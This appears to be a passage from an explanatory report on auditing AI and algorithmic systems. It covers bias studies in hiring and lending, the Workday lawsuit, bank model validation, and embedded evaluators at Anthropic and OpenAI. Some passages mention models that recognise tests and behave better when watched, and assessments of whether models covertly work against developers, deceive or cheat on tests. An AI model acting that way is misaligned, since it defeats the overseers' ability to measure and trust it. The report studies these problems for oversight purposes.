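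The researchers then had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rate the applications. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, though the gaps were smaller for Mistral's models. In further tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the request, left out the interview, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination.

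A mortgage study from the same year found the opposite. Donald Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real loan applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score to make 6,000 versions. The language models they tested recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. With the main model, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. The gap was largest for riskier loans. When the researchers told the model to decide without bias, the approval gap disappeared.

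Anti-bias instructions may not work outside simple tests. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested leading models on hiring decisions and found that these instructions worked when the request was short and artificial. They then added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, and a limit on how many candidates it would interview, and found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favor of Black and female candidates. If a system interviewed 52% of one group and 40% of another, the ratio would be 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule.

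The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks had more success when they identified the quantities inside the models associated with race and sex and neutralized them, which reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case. A bank can do the same only if it can alter the model's internal calculations, so it would need a model with public weights or a supplier willing to do the work.

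A gap that favors a group employers have often mistreated is still a legal problem. US employment law protects everyone from disparate treatment, and in 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof.

### Why the findings conflict

Gaebler and colleagues attribute such conflicts partly to the last stage of training, when developers teach models to give acceptable answers. This removes much of the open prejudice that models pick up from text, but it can leave other biases that are hard to predict. A developer might overcorrect in hiring, where discrimination is a familiar subject, and correct too little in mortgage lending.

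The kind of model matters too. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that convert a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. The models favored White-associated names in 85% of the comparisons. These models don't write answers, so they can't be trained to answer carefully as chatbots can, though a hiring tool may use both kinds of model.

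The information in the request can also change the result. Amit Haim and colleagues asked models for advice about dealing with a named person, such as how much to offer for something the person was selling. Names associated with Black women got the worst results. Giving the model a relevant number, such as an estimate of the item's value, could remove the gaps, but descriptive details sometimes made them larger. The mortgage study likewise found larger gaps for weaker applications. Both results suggest that a name has more influence when the other information leaves the answer in doubt, although this wouldn't explain why the bias disfavors some groups and not others.

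A model may also recognize a short, artificial request as a bias test and respond more carefully than it would to a real application. This might be one reason realistic details brought the gaps back. For all these reasons, a bank can't rely on a published result, whether or not it found bias. The bank has to test its own task, with its own instructions and real documents.

A bank can test a large model for discrimination with fairly simple arithmetic. Suppose it runs 400 loan files through the model twice, once with a white-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding one. With the Black-sounding name, the recommendation stays the same in 382 files, gets worse in 14, and gets better in 4. Some of these changes may be random, but random changes should fall about equally in both directions. If the name had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time.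 The bank therefore has fairly good evidence of bias, even though the recommendation changed in only 18 files.

### What a changed name leaves out

A correspondence test measures whether a system treats otherwise identical applicants differently, which is close to disparate treatment, but it can miss disparate impact completely. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a system that deletes names and pronouns before rating anyone, which would pass every name test even if its ratings had a disparate impact.

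Suppose this system rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year and selects 40% of the rest. If 30% of women and 5% of men have such gaps, it selects 28% of women and 38% of men, so the impact ratio is 0.74. Changing the name on a résumé would not change the result. The disparity comes from the career-gap rule, which the employer would have to justify.

A system can also pass the four-fifths rule while treating individual men and women differently. For example, it might add points for women's names and deduct about as many for career gaps, so that the selection rates come out equal. An employer therefore needs both kinds of test, and a good result on one doesn't make up for a bad result on the other.

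### Advice, drafting and conversation

Many uses of a frontier system have no selection rate because the system doesn't select anyone. A chatbot that explains how to apply for a mortgage might give fuller answers to some customers than to others. The bank would have transcripts of these conversations but no decisions to count.

In 2024 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method for measuring such differences. They took real requests to ChatGPT and generated two answers to each, changing only the user's name. A second language model compared the paired answers and judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. This let the researchers compare answers to a very large number of private conversations without having people read them.

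When asked for five simple projects for "ECE", the model interpreted the abbreviation as early childhood education for a user named Jessica and as electrical and computer engineering for a user named William. Across all requests, the researchers found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases for recent models, and in up to about 1% for an older model on some tasks. These stereotypes were most common in open-ended tasks such as writing stories.

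At a rate of 0.1%, a bank with a million such conversations a year would have about 1,000 harmful cases. The measured rate also depends on the judging model. Its ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time for gender but less often for race, and it could miss biases that it shares with the model being tested.

Comparing pairs can also miss small differences that add up. Suppose the credit-memo chatbot mentions an average of 3.1 risks when a business owner has a Black-sounding name and 2.8 when the name sounds white. Nobody reading two of these memos would call either one prejudiced, but a loan officer who reads hundreds might refuse more Black owners. The bank can look for this by swapping the names in a few hundred files and comparing countable features, such as the number of risks mentioned, the length of the memo, and how often the chatbot recommends further checks.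 It should also measure the loan officers' decisions, because those can have a selection rate even when the memos don't.

### Dividing responsibility between suppliers and employers

Once a test finds a disparity, someone has to correct it, and several firms may have contributed. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe hiring systems built from parts that different firms supply. In simplified form, control is divided like this:

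| Firm | What it controls | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training data and the model's general behavior | Which jobs the model helps to fill, and who gets them |
| Tool vendor | How the tool reads and ranks applications | How the tool performs at each employer |
| Employer | Choice of vendor, settings and cut-off | How the vendor's software works |

Programs and rules that seem harmless separately can discriminate when combined. Suppose a program that reads résumés often misses jobs held abroad. Another program ranks applicants by years of experience, and the employer interviews only those with at least five years. An immigrant with eight years of experience, four of them abroad, is recorded as having four and gets no interview. The vendor of the ranking program could test it on complete work histories and find nothing wrong. The employer's five-year rule might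 also be reasonable if the records were accurate.

The law often makes the firm that knows least about the software responsible for having it tested. Under New York City's Local Law 144, the employer has to obtain the audit, but the vendor can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. The EU's AI Act divides the duties between the firms that provide a system and those that use it. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that a system developed on one company's data may still be biased when another company uses it on different applicants.

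They argue that even with full cooperation, no single firm could see enough to audit the whole system. This is too pessimistic about measurement, because an employer can count who applied and whom it interviewed, whatever happened in between. Finding the cause is harder, but cooperating firms could rerun the same applications, changing one part of the system at a time. In the example, entering the work histories by hand would restore the immigrant's interview and reveal the fault. If two parts cause a disparity only in combination, correcting either one may remove it, so the test can show how to fix the system but not who should pay for the harm.

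### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading US case on a vendor's responsibility concerns Workday, a software company whose products include tools for screening job applicants. Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its software, though not all use it for hiring. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that he was turned down every time. He alleges that Workday's AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability. One of the tools compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

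Workday says employers make the decisions. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software was "participating in the decision-making process". According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the EEOC supported Mobley at that stage and cited its guidance on algorithms in hiring, which it later deleted.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim against Workday. Judge Lin reasoned that the question of whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on older applicants has the same answer for all of them, even if employers give its recommendations different weight. Mobley needed only plausible allegations at this stage, and Workday could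 challenge the group again once both sides had gathered evidence.

Workday has since lost several rulings. In June 2026 Lin ruled that it must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). In July she refused to let it immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). By September the applicants were seeking to bring a class action, and a hearing was set for March 2027 (BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

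Workday responded on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its two filings, which oppose the class action and ask Lin to break up the age group, now more than 15,000 people. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of these people. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. Lin has not ruled on these arguments and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

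To calculate an impact ratio, the oldest test of disparate impact, an expert needs to know whom the software scored and which group each person belonged to. Workday says that the data the applicants obtained contain no ages and that the applicants' expert did not analyze age. If Workday is right about the records, the test may be impossible to run. A vendor or employer that wants to check its own tools has to record which features were on for each application and store applicants' ages where the software can't use them.

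Workday also notes that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect. People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their experiences would look much the same whether or not the features had an effect. A better test would compare the selection rates of all older and younger applicants at each employer before and after it switched a feature on. If the gap widened at those employers but not at the others, the software would be a likely cause.

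## Independent challenge and access for auditors

The job applicants suing Workday can test only what the company's records allow, and only years after the first rejections. Banks try to have someone question a model much earlier, while its developers can still change it. US bank guidance calls this "effective challenge", and it depends on the reviewer's position as well as their methods.

### Three conditions for effective challenge

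In 2011 the Federal Reserve wrote that effective challenge depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence". Its later guidance, SR 26-2, keeps competence and influence but replaces incentives with independence.

Suppose a developer accidentally reverses the sign on years of credit history in the worked scorecard. A reviewer without competence misses the error. A reviewer whose bonus depends on a quick launch may see it and keep quiet. A reviewer without influence reports it, but the lender launches the scorecard anyway. The lender refuses the same good applicants in all three cases.

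Banks also have compliance staff and internal auditors, who ask different questions:

| Reviewer | Question about the scorecard |
|---|---|
| Compliance officer | Did someone sign a validation report before launch? |
| Validator | Is the weight on credit history right, and should the lender use this model at all? |
| Internal auditor | Do our validators find such errors, and do our developers correct them? |

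According to SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on its rigor rather than on how a bank organizes its risk staff. This is reasonable for a bank too small to have a separate validation department. But it makes independence harder to verify, because an examiner can check a reporting line much more easily than rigor.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) classes the evaluations under SR 11-7 as self-assessment because the validator works for the bank. It contrasts these with external audits, in which an independent party checks a system against published criteria and discloses at least part of the result. The researchers work with BABL AI, a company that performs such audits, so they have a stake in the distinction. It is still useful, because even a good validator can protect a bank from its own mistakes without giving outsiders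 much reason to trust the bank.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, made the trades. The office measured its risk with a value-at-risk model, which turns a list of positions into one number, the daily loss that the portfolio should exceed on only 5% of days.

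The bank introduced a new version of this model in late January 2012, when the office was exceeding its risk limits. The switch cut the office's reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, according to the US Senate's 2013 report on the losses, but it did not make the positions any safer.

JPMorgan's own task force, which also reported in 2013, described how the model got through review. Its developer had never built a value-at-risk model before, and the bank didn't give him the help he asked for. A separate Model Review Group examined his work but required only limited back-testing and didn't analyze the results sufficiently. The group noticed that staff were calculating the figures by hand in spreadsheets, which it called "error prone", but it approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the calculation, and nobody followed up.

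One of the spreadsheets was supposed to measure how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the correct result is 0.2/2.1, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 0.2/4.2, or 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every movement. The task force thought this had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the value at risk. The new method differed from the old one in other ways too, so the mistake may not explain the whole fall.

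In April the bank reported that the office's value at risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

On paper, JPMorgan had met the conditions for effective challenge. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months, the reviewers belonged to a separate group with the authority to withhold approval, and there was a review, an approval and an action plan. But the reviewers' independence and influence were weakest when the business most wanted a lower risk estimate. The task force found that they had been under pressure to finish quickly. There was some evidence that they sped up as a result, which may have made them more willing to overlook the operational problems.

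### HireVue's 2020 audit

HireVue sells software that employers use to record and score job interviews. After critics attacked its analysis of applicants' faces, it hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to review its algorithms in 2020.

ORCAA examined one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. It identified the concerns of stakeholders, including applicants, and considered how HireVue dealt with them. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the audit had found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

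Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and disagreed with that account. He argued that the audit covered only one use, so it couldn't show that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. It had not examined the products that had drawn the criticism: facial analysis, which HireVue was phasing out, and the assessments that predict how well an employee will perform.

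ORCAA was competent to do the audit, but HireVue paid for it, agreed to its narrow scope, and wrote the announcement that most people would read. Under such terms, an auditor can do an honest job and the client can still overstate the results. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

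An audit can be useful even when the company being audited pays for it. Another hiring company, pymetrics, paid Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University for an audit published in 2021. It gave them its source code, and they checked its specific claim that the software tested models against the four-fifths rule before using them. Readers could see which claim the researchers had confirmed and what the audit left open, including whether the games in pymetrics' tests predicted good work.

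Lam and colleagues list several ways to protect a paid auditor's independence. Governments could select the auditor, make auditors legally liable for false assurances, or forbid them to sell other services to the same client. HireVue's auditor would also have been in a stronger position if its contract had let it correct public statements about its findings.

### Validating a model that the vendor keeps secret

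A bank that buys a model may not be able to give its validators what Wilson's team received. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology that a bank would have if it had built the model itself. But it says the principles of model risk management still apply, and that sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's design, development data and performance.

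A bank can nearly meet this expectation for a vendor's scorecard without the vendor's help. It can recover the worked scorecard from four well-chosen applications and check the scorecard's predictions against its own loan records. It still won't learn whose past loans the vendor used, so it may not foresee how the scorecard will perform in a recession.

The same approach reveals almost nothing about how a frontier model was designed. SR 26-2 doesn't apply to generative AI, but a bank that followed its principles anyway would have no way to study the development data. It could ask the supplier for more information, rely on someone else who had seen the data, or limit its use of the model to what its own tests can support.

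The guidance lets outside parties validate vendor products. If hundreds of banks use the same model, one well-qualified team could examine it for all of them and save a lot of repeated work. Each bank would still have to test its own instructions, tools and documents.

### What each level of access can show

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at minimum have black-box access, which lets them send a system inputs of their choice and observe the outputs. Auditors can use this access before launch, on any kind of model, without exposing the supplier's code or data. It also gives direct evidence of what the system does, whereas a bias found in the training data may not appear in the finished system.

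Auditors with only black-box access can't tell what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues for white-box access to a model's weights and intermediate quantities. White-box access lets auditors search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, and train a copy of the model further to see whether it has hidden abilities. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training methods, data and the developer's own test results.

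| Access | A conclusion it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The system recommends refusal more often when an applicant has a Black-sounding name | Why it does so, and what it does with inputs nobody tried |
| Internal workings | Suppressing the quantities linked to recognizing tests makes the model misbehave more | Whether training rewarded the misbehavior |
| Training and test records | The training data contained the benchmark's questions | Whether staff knew and reported the score anyway |
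| Staff and their messages | A tester warned of a fault before launch, and managers overruled the tester | How often the fault occurs in use |

Later rows don't replace earlier ones. For example, an auditor who has read every internal message still has to query the system to measure its error rate.

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which requires the auditor to decide in advance who has the burden of proof. Suppose a vendor says its chatbot gives customers wrong information about fees in less than 1% of conversations, and an auditor samples 300 independent conversations. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the sample would contain three errors on average.

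- If the auditor has to disprove the vendor's claim, the vendor fails only when there are seven or more errors. Chance would produce that many about 3% of the time at a true rate of 1%, whereas it would produce six or more about 8% of the time.
- If the vendor has to prove its claim, it passes only when there are no errors. At a true rate of 1%, chance would produce a clean sample 0.99^300 of the time, or about 5%.

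When an audit finds one to six errors, the verdict depends entirely on who has to prove what. A regulator that requires an audit without specifying this leaves the most important choice to the auditor or the auditor's client.

Black-box access is probably enough for most audits of hiring and lending tools, where the main concern is whom the system selects. It is less adequate for judging a frontier model that may recognize when it is being tested. An auditor needs access to at least the model's internal workings or records of its ordinary use to find out whether good behavior in a test would continue outside it.

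### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

The first team came from the nonprofit METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October and compared the team to resident bank examiners. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to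 redact some sensitive information.

These redactions mattered almost immediately, when the team published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The assessment covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

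METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than HireVue's arrangement, since readers know where the gaps are. But they have to trust METR's judgment about those gaps, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lam and colleagues describe a related problem, which the accounting scholar Michael Power called a "regress of mistrust". When outsiders can't see how an auditor reached a conclusion, their doubts shift from the company to the auditor.

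### Embedded assessments at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its description of their work:

| Assessor | Subject of the assessment |
|---|---|
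| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |

Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

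Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because outsiders can test released models to some extent but have no other way to learn about internal ones.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

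NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about management might well decide to say nothing.

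OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Testing the arrangements against the three conditions

The embedded assessors meet the condition of competence best. Apollo Research and METR have spent years studying how models deceive people and cheat on tests, so they know much more about their subject than JPMorgan's developer knew about value at risk. Apollo has also helped OpenAI test its methods for preventing such behavior, so some of what Apollo now assesses may build on work it took part in. Lam and colleagues warn that auditors who run tests themselves may lack the distance to judge those tests.

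The assessors vary in their independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could withstand losing access to any one developer. But Gyges notes that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if the staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors. Mowshowitz describes Goodfire's role as close to contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

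Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming agent, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate and that pooled or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet.

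Influence is the weakest condition in both arrangements. The companies adopted them voluntarily, and Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

OpenAI's assessors do have one important route to influence. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there directly. Because the committee can delay a release, a report to its members is much harder to ignore than one that goes only to the research team.

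Publication also gives an assessor some influence, because a company may change its plans to avoid a damaging report. This works only if the report comes out before the decision and still contains its evidence after redaction. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating concerns. A six-week pilot could miss most of a model's development.

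### How a bank examiner differs

Examiners from the OCC have powers that no embedded assessor has:

| | OCC examiner | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | OCC | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval |
| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees | METR raises its own funds | Transluce, apart from computing and equipment |
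| Access | All the bank's affairs, and officers under oath | Similar to an employee's | Agreed models, tests and records |
| Who can end the review | Congress, by changing the law | Either side | Ends after six weeks |
| Publication | Findings stay confidential, though formal orders are usually public | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions and nothing on internal models |
| Who can stop an unsafe activity | OCC, by legal order | Anthropic | OpenAI |

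Banks pay for the OCC's work, so who pays an auditor matters less than whether the company being audited can withhold the money. A bank that dislikes an examiner's findings can't cancel the examination, and obstructing it is a crime. The OCC can also fine a bank or remove its officers. It doesn't normally approve each scorecard before a bank uses it. The 2026 limits on supervisory criticism have made it harder to act on what examiners find, but banks still have to take the possibility of an order seriously.

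These powers don't guarantee a good review. The OCC had dozens of examiners stationed at JPMorgan in 2012. The Senate report found that they didn't investigate the Chief Investment Office's repeated breaches of its risk limits, even though the bank had reported them, and didn't notice when some regular reports stopped arriving. METR's six employees may understand Anthropic's models better than those examiners understood the derivatives. METR can also tell the public what it thinks, while an examiner's concerns can remain secret for years.

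METR's staff therefore resemble resident examiners in where they sit and how much they can see, but the comparison is misleading about what happens if the company disagrees with them.

### Trade secrets, security and the shortage of reviewers

AI companies have good reasons to limit access. A rival that learned how a model was trained could save months of work, and someone who stole its weights could remove its safeguards. Anthropic cites commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse as reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety.

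These are better arguments for controlling how auditors work than for keeping them out. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors test a model's internal workings without being able to copy its weights, in secure rooms if necessary and under contracts that penalize leaks. Bank examiners routinely see trade secrets. When a company has to redact a public report, an outside body could read the full version and judge whether the redactions were justified. OpenAI's arrangement partly does this by sending the full findings to the Foundation's committee, although the committee isn't outside the organization.

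More reviewers give attackers more people to target. In 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models and, in a later incident, probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. GovAI argues that embedding assessors at the developer can allow deeper access under stronger security controls. This is plausible because embedded assessors work on the developer's premises and devices. A company worried about leaks therefore has a reason to prefer them to remote reviewers.

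The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what outsiders believe about two of the leading developers. Lam and colleagues suggest indirect verification, in which the company runs the tests and the auditor checks their quality. This takes fewer experts and is close to what Transluce is doing. But it depends on the company's records being complete, and an auditor who sees only what the company chose to submit may end up in ORCAA's position.

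A bank can do much of its own challenge without these specialists. JPMorgan's reviewers, for example, could have found the spreadsheet error by checking one division by hand. A bank's reviewers can also test whether a chatbot writes accurate credit memos and whether a payments agent stays within its limit, if they have access to the files and the authority to delay a launch. None of OpenAI's four assessors is studying either question.
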